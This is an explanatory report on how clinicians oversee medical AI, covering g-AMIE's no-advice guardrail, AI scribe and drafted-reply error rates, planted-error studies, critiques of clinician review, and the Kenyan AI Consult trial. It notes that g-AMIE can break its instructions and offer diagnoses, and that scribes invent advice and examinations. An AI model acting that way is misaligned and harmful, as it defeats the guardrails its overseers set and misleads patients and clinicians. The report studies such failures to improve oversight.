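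A warning that works in a trial may also lose credibility in a clinic, where errors are rarer. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the Lahore trial, about 89% of red lights mark wrong recommendations. If one in 20 is wrong, only about 30% do. If clinicians find that most red lights are false alarms, they may start to ignore them all. One of the trial's aims, according to its registry record, is to compare the effects of the different colours. Before launch, a clinic should count how often the light is wrong on its own patients' records and test how staff respond when some lights are misleading.

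### Advice that waits for a physician

Another way to limit wrong advice is to withhold it from the patient until a physician approves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of AMIE that Google built to work this way. The chatbot, which runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, interviews the patient but must not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment, tests or other steps tailored to that person.

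The chatbot first collects the patient's history, then asks questions that help it choose between possible diagnoses, which it does not share with the patient. Finally, it summarises the patient's answers and asks the patient to correct any mistakes. Before each reply reaches the patient, another part of the system checks it for individual advice and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times. The system has this separate check because patients often ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may offer a diagnosis despite its instructions.

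After the interview, g-AMIE drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reviews them later, so they can oversee interviews without sitting through them. The review screen, which Google designed with ten practising doctors, shows the original conversation, the note and the message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient. But g-AMIE is banned from giving individual advice, and taken literally, that ban would also prevent it from telling someone with signs of a stroke to go to hospital. A clinic that adopted the design would need a separate, immediate route for emergencies.

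Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios in which actors played patients by text. They compared it with 20 early-career primary care physicians and with 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Neither g-AMIE nor the clinicians in these two groups were allowed to give advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who or what had written them.

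g-AMIE followed the guardrail against giving individual advice in 54 of its 60 interviews (90.0%). The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did about as well (91.7%), while the physicians followed it in 71.7%. g-AMIE asked about more of the warning signs that examiners considered important than either group of clinicians, but it still covered only 64.2% of them. This gap is serious because the design relies on later review. A physician who reads the conversation can correct a wrong diagnosis, but if the chatbot never asked about chest pain, she has to notice the missing question and contact the patient.

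The physicians' review was not very reliable. They accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent raters found that the edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in about four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. The raters considered the physician's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In the rest, the physician had usually failed to edit the note properly. Trust in AI is unlikely to be the main reason for these errors, since the physicians did not know which notes came from AI. They had a median of 12 years' experience, and the researchers had told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient.

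g-AMIE with its overseeing physicians still did better overall than either group of clinicians with theirs. Those clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way, however, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates them. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation. The figure for full consultations comes from an earlier study, and doctors do not usually consult by typing, so the saving in an ordinary clinic could be quite different.

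The later study in Boston did not test this guardrail. AMIE, by then running on the newer Gemini 2.5 models, told patients about possible diagnoses during the chat, while a doctor watched by video call, ready to interrupt. No doctor had to stop a conversation. Doctors added something on three occasions, for example to rule out an emergency or to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. If 3% of such conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100, so the study cannot exclude a rate that high.

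AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of 98 cases and ranked it first in 56%. In 52 of those cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis. Some of the clinicians who made that diagnosis had probably read AMIE's list, which could have made the list look more accurate than it was. Others had not read it. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned after the visits, clinicians reported having had no chance to look at the conversation or its summary beforehand.

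g-AMIE is designed to send the patient's message only after a physician approves it, but a busy physician could approve it without reading the conversation. Only a study in ordinary practice can show how often that would happen. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* says that a nationwide randomised study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, is ongoing.

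## Clinicians checking each output

Google designed g-AMIE so that a physician reads each message before the patient does. Hospitals rely on a similar check for AI scribes and AI-drafted replies, in which a clinician corrects and signs each draft. How well this check protects patients depends on how many errors the drafts contain and how many of them clinicians catch.

### From draft to signature

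Suppose a patient sees a doctor about tiredness. An AI scribe records the visit, software transcribes the recording, and an LLM selects what seems clinically relevant and arranges it as a note. The doctor reads the draft, changes what she thinks is wrong, and signs it. From then on, other clinicians treat the note as the doctor's own account of the visit.

Errors can enter at each step. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a cardiology clinic, describes a scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care, an error anyone would notice. The clinic also found a line advising the patient to continue chemotherapy, which the scribe had added after the patient described their history of cancer. That line looks normal in a medical note, so only someone who knew that nobody had given the advice would delete it.

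To check the note properly, the doctor has to compare it with the consultation. Her memory of it is the quickest source, but it fades as she sees more patients. The transcript is more complete, but a 15-minute conversation at 130 words a minute produces about 2,000 words, which take eight minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The transcript also omits anything she saw but did not say aloud, such as a limp.

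To check a summary of a patient's history, a clinician has to compare it with the record it condenses. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took over seven minutes on average to read and absorb simulated primary-care records, and a standard appointment in England lasts ten. A clinician with time to read the full record would have little need for the summary.

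A clinician checking a drafted reply has to compare it with the patient's message and the record, and consider whether the message contains enough information to answer. Researchers at Dartmouth compared drafts from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models with clinicians' own replies. According to C4TBH, the AI drafts often lacked relevant follow-up questions. If a patient writes that her new tablets make her dizzy, a reply about drinking more water may be dangerous even if it contains no false statement, because nobody has asked whether she has fainted.

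Advice on diagnosis or treatment takes the most work to verify. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides this work into three steps. The physician first checks that the cited sources exist and contain the claims, then that the model has interpreted them correctly, including their limitations. Finally, the physician decides whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient. Ashoo, a physician, points out that doing all this involves much of the work that the model was supposed to save.

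### Why omissions are harder to find

A doctor reviewing a draft note can check each statement in it for errors, but to notice a missing fact, she has to recall the important facts from the consultation and look for each one in the note.

Software that checks notes has the same difficulty. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. They asked LLMs, set up in eight ways, to score the notes against the transcript. When the error was an added or altered statement, the LLMs scored the flawed note below the sound one in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the error was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

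The LLMs did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of sound notes. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so both missed most of the notes with omissions. Both versions failed when the missing fact was mentioned elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section omitted a finding that the conclusion relied on. A doctor could try the same method by writing down the few facts that matter most before she opens the draft, but Fox and his co-authors tested it only on software.

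Fox and colleagues point out that physicians in an experiment by Biro and colleagues caught omissions and false statements at roughly the same rate. One would expect physicians, too, to miss more omissions. Perhaps they didn't because people who read a draft for sense, without comparing it with anything, miss most errors of both kinds.

### Experiments with planted errors

In a 2025 experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages each, with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. The researchers checked whether each physician removed the error before "sending" the reply.

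In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two thirds of the four flawed drafts. Each was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician dealt with all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians agreed that the AI drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without changing a word. That is at most nine physicians per draft, whereas at least 13 left the error in. So for each flawed draft, at least four physicians edited the text and still missed the error. A hospital that counts edits as proof of checking would have counted those four as careful reviewers.

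Neither summary names the model used for the drafts. That matters less than it would in a test of a model's accuracy, because the researchers chose which errors the physicians would see. The experiment was also small. Physicians reading simulated messages know less about the patients than they would about their own, and they have less reason to be careful because nobody will be hurt.

A study from September 2026 found even lower detection. Junior clinicians in simulated encounters spotted 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians spotted none, as Ashoo reports. Detection did not improve when more was at stake for the patient, which suggests that clinicians don't check more carefully when an error could do serious harm. More experienced clinicians might have done better.

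### Error rates in scribe notes

Experimenters decide how many errors to plant, so these studies cannot show how often real drafts are wrong. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) measured this at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe, which the paper does not name, for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts from their own visits.

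The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they rated an error as posing a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected. One such draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. The physicians noticed no faults in two thirds of the drafts. The true error rates may be higher, because a physician who had forgotten part of the visit would not have reported that the draft left it out. The physicians were volunteers, and most assessed fewer notes than the researchers had asked for.

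Physicians signed 143 of the 960 notes in the supplier's records (14.9%) without any edits. They may still have read these notes, since many drafts may have needed no correction. Together with Biro's result, this shows that the amount of editing is a poor measure of checking, since even a careless reader may change a lot.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested more recent products. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026, producing 565 notes. The suppliers did not disclose the version of any product. LLMs searched the notes for errors, then two models from different companies tried to refute each suspected error, with a third model to break ties. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

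Some of these errors, the invented identities and dates, would be rarer in a hospital that connects the scribe to its patient records. Excluding them lowers the figure to 24.8%. Most of the remaining errors seem real, since a physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

The most useful result in the census may be that the error rate depends heavily on the reviewer's standard. Fox's team had the same model review about a fifth of the notes again, with a more lenient instruction about what counted as an error. The share of suspected errors that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of these notes contained an error. A hospital therefore cannot compare two suppliers' error rates unless the same reviewers applied the same rules to both.

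A low error rate per sentence can still mean that many notes contain errors. In 2025, Asgari and colleagues had doctors annotate 12,999 sentences from LLM-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If each note has 30 sentences and errors fall at random, about 36% of notes would contain a hallucination and about 18% would contain a serious one. These shares would be lower if errors cluster in a few notes.

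Clinicians also make errors when they write unaided. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found errors in 14.6% of 800 consecutive reports from ordinary practice, most often omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a supplier's own study that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and in 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. A hospital should therefore judge a scribe by whether the signed notes are better or worse than the ones its clinicians wrote before, rather than by whether they are perfect.

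### How many errors get through

These two kinds of study make it possible to estimate how many errors end up in signed notes:

**Errors that pass = outputs × error rate × (1 − share caught)**

If a hospital's clinicians sign 100,000 AI-drafted notes a year, and 5.3% of the drafts contain a serious error, as at UC Davis, then 5,300 drafts a year contain one. The table applies the catch rates from the two experiments to these drafts, and a hypothetical 90% rate for comparison.

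| Share of errors caught | Serious errors signed per year | Per working day (250 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8% (junior clinicians, hallucinations) | 4,460 | 18 |
| 33.4% (Biro, drafted replies) | 3,530 | 14 |
| 90% (imagined) | 530 | 2 |

These figures are only illustrative. Both measured catch rates come from simulations of other tasks, and a doctor may catch more errors in a note about a visit she has just had. A serious error in a note also won't necessarily cause an injury, because a pharmacist or the patient may notice it first.

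By this formula, a review that catches a third of errors reduces harm as much as a model that makes a third fewer errors, so a hospital with limited money should consider spending it on a better scribe as well as on more careful reading. But if clinicians then check less, the hospital may lose part of the benefit of the better scribe.

Review also takes time, which these tools are mainly supposed to save. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies in which AI scribes moderately reduced documentation work, though results differed widely and most studies were of low quality. The saving also depends on what the scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports a comparison covering 710 emergency visits, in which physicians spent more time in the notes with Abridge, an AI scribe, than with a human scribe.

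Suppose a scribe in the same hospital saves three minutes per note, or 5,000 hours a year, when doctors read the draft quickly. Checking each note for another two minutes would take 3,333 of those hours. If that raised the catch rate from one third to two thirds, doctors would stop about 1,770 more serious errors, with nearly two hours of extra checking for each. Many hospitals would consider that worthwhile. But if doctors spent eight minutes per note reading the full transcript, it would take 13,333 hours, more than two and a half times what the scribe saved.

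Clinicians have less time to spare for checking drafted replies. New York University researchers found that drafts cut response times by about 20 seconds per message, or 7%, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Spending an extra half-minute on the patient's record would more than cancel that saving. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies and describes the measured time savings as inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

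The Dartmouth study, which drew on 146,000 messages between patients and their primary-care physicians, went further and concluded that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) attributes this to errors and unnecessary detail in the drafts. According to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (2026), the researchers measured how closely each draft matched what a physician would write. That is an indirect measure of editing time, and some clinicians may be happy to send a good reply that differs from their own.

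A hospital can make better use of doctors' review time by directing it to the parts of the note where errors are most common or most dangerous. In the census of three scribes, missing or wrong information about allergies and medication was the largest group of errors. A doctor who always checks those lines and the treatment plan may catch more of the serious errors in one minute than she would by spending that minute on the whole note, but she would be more likely to miss errors elsewhere.

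### The case against relying on this check

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks policymakers ask too much of clinicians. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) describes how regulators and hospitals each do part of the work of governing medical AI and leave much of it to the clinician treating the patient. In his view, most clinicians are poorly prepared for that work.

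Price describes obstacles to checking that better motivation would not remove. He told Michigan Law that clinicians often lack the time to double-check and that many of them trained before medical schools taught anything about AI. Automation bias affects even those who know about it. Doctors also cannot detect some faults from a single case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* recounts one of his examples, a program for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that worked at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere. The program had learned to recognise features of the hospital instead of signs of disease.

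His other main objection is that the expert is often absent. A tool that does part of an eye specialist's job is most valuable where there is no eye specialist. Requiring a specialist to confirm every result would rule out using the tool in those places, and confirmation by someone less qualified would mean little. Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar point in their *Lancet* Viewpoint about low- and middle-income countries, where clinicians care for very large numbers of patients. They call oversight that assumes a person is always available "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing" in those settings.

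The Viewpoint, which regards the check as largely symbolic, also objects that it obscures who is responsible, because a signature makes it look as if one person made the decision when developers and managers had already determined most of what she could see and do. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, illustrates this with an ultrasound scan. The doctor thinks a lump in the thyroid is a harmless cyst, but the AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be blamed if the tool was right. Agreeing is therefore easier for her even when she has good reason to disagree.

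The critics propose different remedies. Price would first give clinicians a clear and limited task, such as explaining a result kindly or checking its accuracy, since these require different skills. In the long run, he wants regulators to evaluate some tools for use with little or no expert supervision, and experts to audit random samples of the tools' output. Abulibdeh's group wants AI to be one input among several in clinical discussions, and communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems. It would also move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Nobody has shown that any of these arrangements catches more errors than review by a clinician.

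### What the clinician can add

The planted-error studies show that clinicians often miss errors, but not that they are unable to catch them. Defenders of review can reply that it works when reviewers have the knowledge, time, authority and practical means to intervene, and that a hospital that provides none of these has not really tried it.

Some evidence supports this reply. When Taylor's team asked physicians to look for four specific faults in draft notes for their own patients, they found at least one in about a third of the drafts. Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds, excluding reading time. Nobody checked how many faults the physicians missed, so their catch rate is unknown, but they were clearly not approving drafts blindly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review of 140 studies, also reports that targeted training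 was associated with better performance and more appropriate reliance, especially among novices. Training alone is not enough, however, since the physicians in the first Lahore trial still followed wrong advice after completing a 20-hour course.

A strong reason to have clinicians check each output is that they have information the model lacks. An AI scribe works from sound alone, so it cannot record that the patient winced or looked frightened, as *Beyond human ears* notes. In the UC Davis pilot, one draft listed an anxiety drug as the patient's when the patient's spouse took it. The doctor who held the conversation could correct that at once, whereas a second model reading the same ambiguous transcript might repeat the mistake.

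This advantage is greatest when the clinician is checking notes of her own visits. It is smaller for a reply to a patient she barely knows, and smaller still for a summary of records that the model has processed but she has never read. A hospital could therefore reasonably rely on a doctor to check her own visit notes, but not on a locum to check a summary of 20 years of someone else's notes.

Price and the defenders of review both reject the idea that a signature is enough, and Price's short-term proposals would supply several of the missing conditions. They differ mainly over what to do where a health service cannot provide those conditions. Price would look for tools that are safe without expert review. Defenders could answer that a service without the means to check a tool's output is also unlikely to notice when the tool fails.

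### Whether a model does better alone

Some researchers go further and argue that on some tasks a model working alone beats a clinician who uses it, so review makes the result worse. The best-known evidence is a 2024 randomised trial in which fifty physicians diagnosed written cases. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of two points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources.

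In a later trial, the same researchers asked 92 physicians how they would manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) than those without it, but took about two minutes longer per case. They did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone, and the physicians in Everett's trial did not outperform the customised GPT-4 they used.

The DKFZ dermatology study shows that physicians working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians who had its answers were right in 608. In 67 decisions, CORA was right and the physicians were wrong. They kept a wrong answer in 61 of these and gave up a right answer that CORA shared in the other six. In 31 decisions, the physicians kept a right answer although CORA was wrong.

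The formula for errors that pass counts only the errors a reviewer fails to remove, not those she introduces, which here outnumbered the ones she prevented. Similarly, the physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's cases made edits that worsened the diagnosis more often than they improved it.

Broader evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, but they did better than people without AI in 85% of the studies. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that clinician-AI teams seldom outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

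Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise two 2026 meta-analyses, by Wang and by Chen. Clinicians with an LLM did better on average than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis. The effect varied with the model, study design and type of case, and both the risk of bias and the tendency to publish favourable results remained substantial. These analyses therefore support giving clinicians an LLM more clearly than removing the clinician.

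One reason teams disappoint is that clinicians ignore good advice. In a study of 227 radiologists, an AI model for chest X-rays was more accurate than most of them by one common measure, yet its advice did not improve their average accuracy. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose laboratory ran the study, thinks this was because the radiologists gave its advice too little weight. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, he proposes that the AI handle the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest. The X-ray model was not generative, and the proposal would be riskier with an LLM, which may be just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

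Inexperience with the tools is another possible reason. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced generative model, so practice might narrow the gap. But GPT-4 is long out of date, and better models could widen the gap again by leaving fewer errors for physicians to correct.

The claim's greater weakness is that the model in these trials was not really working alone, because somebody had already examined the patient and selected the facts. A written case also cannot show that the patient misunderstood a question or cannot afford the treatment, and it includes no follow-up appointment where a clinician could notice that the diagnosis was wrong. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o did much worse when members of the public described the scenarios to it than when it received them in full.

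The comparison also provides little evidence about AI scribes and drafted replies. Strong and colleagues treat checking a draft as a different kind of work from reaching a diagnosis with AI, with its own risks, such as unrecorded effort and passive checking. Of their 140 studies, published between 2015 and October 2025, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation and only 11 concerned documentation or administration. Those 11 mostly examined whether staff found the tool useful, and four compared the quality of the output with a correct answer.

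About 86% of the 140 studies reported a positive result, but the reviewers warn against reading this as an estimate of how well such tools work. Most studies used short-term measures such as accuracy or time, and few tracked whether patients' treatment or health changed. A more accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it and the treatment is available.

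## Trials and continuous monitoring in live care

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' health. The trial used a later version of AI Consult than the one that had sometimes given harmful advice in 16 Kenyan clinics.

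### The AI Consult trial

Penda Health, a private social enterprise, runs the clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the electronic record with AI Consult and 51 to use the same record without it. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the main analysis. They excluded emergencies and planned visits such as vaccinations.

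AI Consult works in the background. When an officer finishes one part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves to the next, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions that reflect Kenyan guidelines. The model returns advice and a colour: green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones. A red alert pops up, and the officer has to acknowledge it but can then ignore the advice.

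The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events. Neither group knew which patients' officers had used the tool.

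| | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospitalisation | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

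An odds ratio below 1 means the event was less common with the tool. All four intervals include 1, so chance could explain each difference.

Independent reviewers attributed none of the deaths or hospitalisations to AI Consult. But finding no such event in 4,693 patients is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,600. The researchers call the tool safe in the paper's abstract, but they acknowledge in the discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm.

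### Why the adjusted ratio points the other way

Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool in the raw percentages, which pool all patients in each group. The adjusted odds ratio, which accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, suggests the tool may have prevented some failures.

The two groups drew their patients from the clinics in different proportions. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI Consult group but 9% of the comparison group. For the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 2% and 13%. If patients at Zimmerman tended to do worse for reasons unrelated to the tool, they would have raised the AI Consult group's failure rate even if the tool helped them.

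In an invented example, a tool cuts the failure rate by a quarter in each of two clinics, but most of the patients treated with it attend the clinic where failure is common. When the two clinics' results are combined, the tool can appear to increase failures.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
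| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

This is called Simpson's paradox, and it is the most likely explanation for the Kenyan result. It is unproven because the paper gives the number of patients at each clinic but not the number of failures. Individual officers may also have contributed, because an officer with many patients and an unusually high failure rate affects the raw percentage more than the adjusted ratio.

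The estimated effect favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. This support is weaker than it appears, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The adjusted ratio is the better comparison when the groups are this uneven, but it depends on the adjustment being right. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the other. That difference of 32 patients is larger than the difference of 8 between the groups' failure counts (102 and 94). The missing patients could therefore have changed the result, so the trial establishes neither a benefit nor a harm.

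### How many patients a trial needs

The number of patients needed depends on how common failure is and how much the tool reduces it. If p₁ is the failure rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it, a standard formula is:

**Patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one where none exists.

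Agweyu and colleagues planned for the tool to halve treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. For that difference, the sample-size formula gives about 2,300 patients per group. They multiplied their own estimate by 1.5, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, and added a margin for patients lost to follow-up. The same steps bring the formula's total to about 7,700 patients, and they aimed to enroll 9,000.

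Halving treatment failure was an ambitious target for a tool that only gives advice. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial needs about 11,000 patients per group before these allowances and about 18,000 after them. The larger figure means a total nearly four times the Kenyan trial's enrolment. The researchers' best estimate was a fall of that size, five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was therefore too small to detect such an effect reliably.

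Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospitalisations would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and those running the trial decided not to extend it. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary-care conditions get better with little treatment, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. Researchers could instead test such tools on sicker patients. If treatment fails in 10% of patients, detecting the same 25% relative reduction, to 7.5%, takes only about 2,000 patients per group before allowances.

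### Notes, time and costs

The clearest benefit was in the notes. The family physicians rated 2,000 records. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan and 1.68 times as high for completeness. The university's headline that the tool improved clinicians' decisions is based on these ratings.

But the physicians judged what officers had written, and the software lets officers copy its suggestions into the record, so a better note may reflect better care or only a better description of the same care. The prescribing results give little sign of better care. Officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, or to diagnose or treat high blood pressure or malnutrition. They classed fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%), perhaps because the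 model identified some of them as already diabetic.

Patients never saw the AI Consult screen. The 826 who completed a survey gave a median satisfaction score of four out of five in both groups, and 95% thought their consultation had been the right length. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, though consultations with the tool tended to be slightly longer.

Running the model cost four US cents per patient, not counting other costs such as software development, training and monitoring. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool (4 to 25 cents), although the researchers decided to make this comparison only after the trial.

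### A thousand red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The physicians judged the officer's decision on whether to follow the advice justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716.

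The officers' main error was relying too little on the advice. Even if the physicians faulted all 232 refusals, they must also have faulted at least 484 decisions to follow the advice fully or partly. Only 82 outputs fell short of "mostly safe", so at least 402 of those decisions were about good advice. The officers most likely acted on part of it and left out something important.

Some officers may have had good reasons that the record did not show. For example, a patient may have been unable to afford a test, or may already have left for the pharmacy when the alert appeared.

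Evidence of overreliance comes mainly from an earlier version of the tool, which officers had to open by clicking a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of 1,469 encounters from July to September 2024, when the model was again GPT-4o. Officers acted on 58% of the harmful outputs. In 547 encounters, the officer's first notes contained an existing risk. The tool's advice mitigated that risk in only 118 of them (22%), fully in 67 and partly in 51.

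Officers' habit of leaving their notes as they are can produce both overreliance and underreliance, so they do not necessarily find harmful advice more convincing than good advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that many were judgement calls and that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer "follows" such advice by doing nothing, while acting on a correction takes effort. In 62% of all encounters, officers changed nothing in response to the tool.

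### The earlier study with OpenAI

Before the trial, Penda and OpenAI had tested the automatic version of AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025 (the two groups in its table add up to 39,579). Penda gave the tool, which again ran on GPT-4o, to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians then rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool.

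They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered these calls.

OpenAI had a strong interest in a good result. It funded the study, employed seven of the 18 authors, selected the physicians who rated the records, and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis, although it gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

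Despite these differences, both studies found better records and no clear effect on patients. The figures in the earlier study imply that the physicians saw a treatment error in about 55% of visits without the tool, but only 2% of patients in the trial's comparison group had a treatment failure. Most errors in a record apparently do no harm that researchers can detect within two weeks, so reducing them by 13% may do little for patients in that time.

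Penda also promoted the tool more actively in the earlier study. Colleagues coached officers who ignored alerts, and managers showed each officer how they compared with others. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, in a company with just over 100 officers, so some officers in the trial's comparison group had probably used AI Consult before. They may have kept good habits from it, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

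### Drift and new versions

A trial measures a tool over a limited period, and the tool may perform differently later. This change in performance over time is called drift, and it is caused by new patients, new practice or a new model version. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, notes that performance can change even if nobody modifies the model, for example because a disease becomes more common or a hospital changes its coding system. In Kenya, a new national guideline could immediately make a tool's previously correct advice wrong.

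GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, does not learn from the visits it comments on. Its answers change when OpenAI releases a new version, when Penda rewrites the instructions, or when officers begin to write different notes. In Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*, Lawrence Tallon, head of the UK's medicines and devices regulator, says of AI products that "they learn, they adapt, they drift", which is misleading for a tool like AI Consult.

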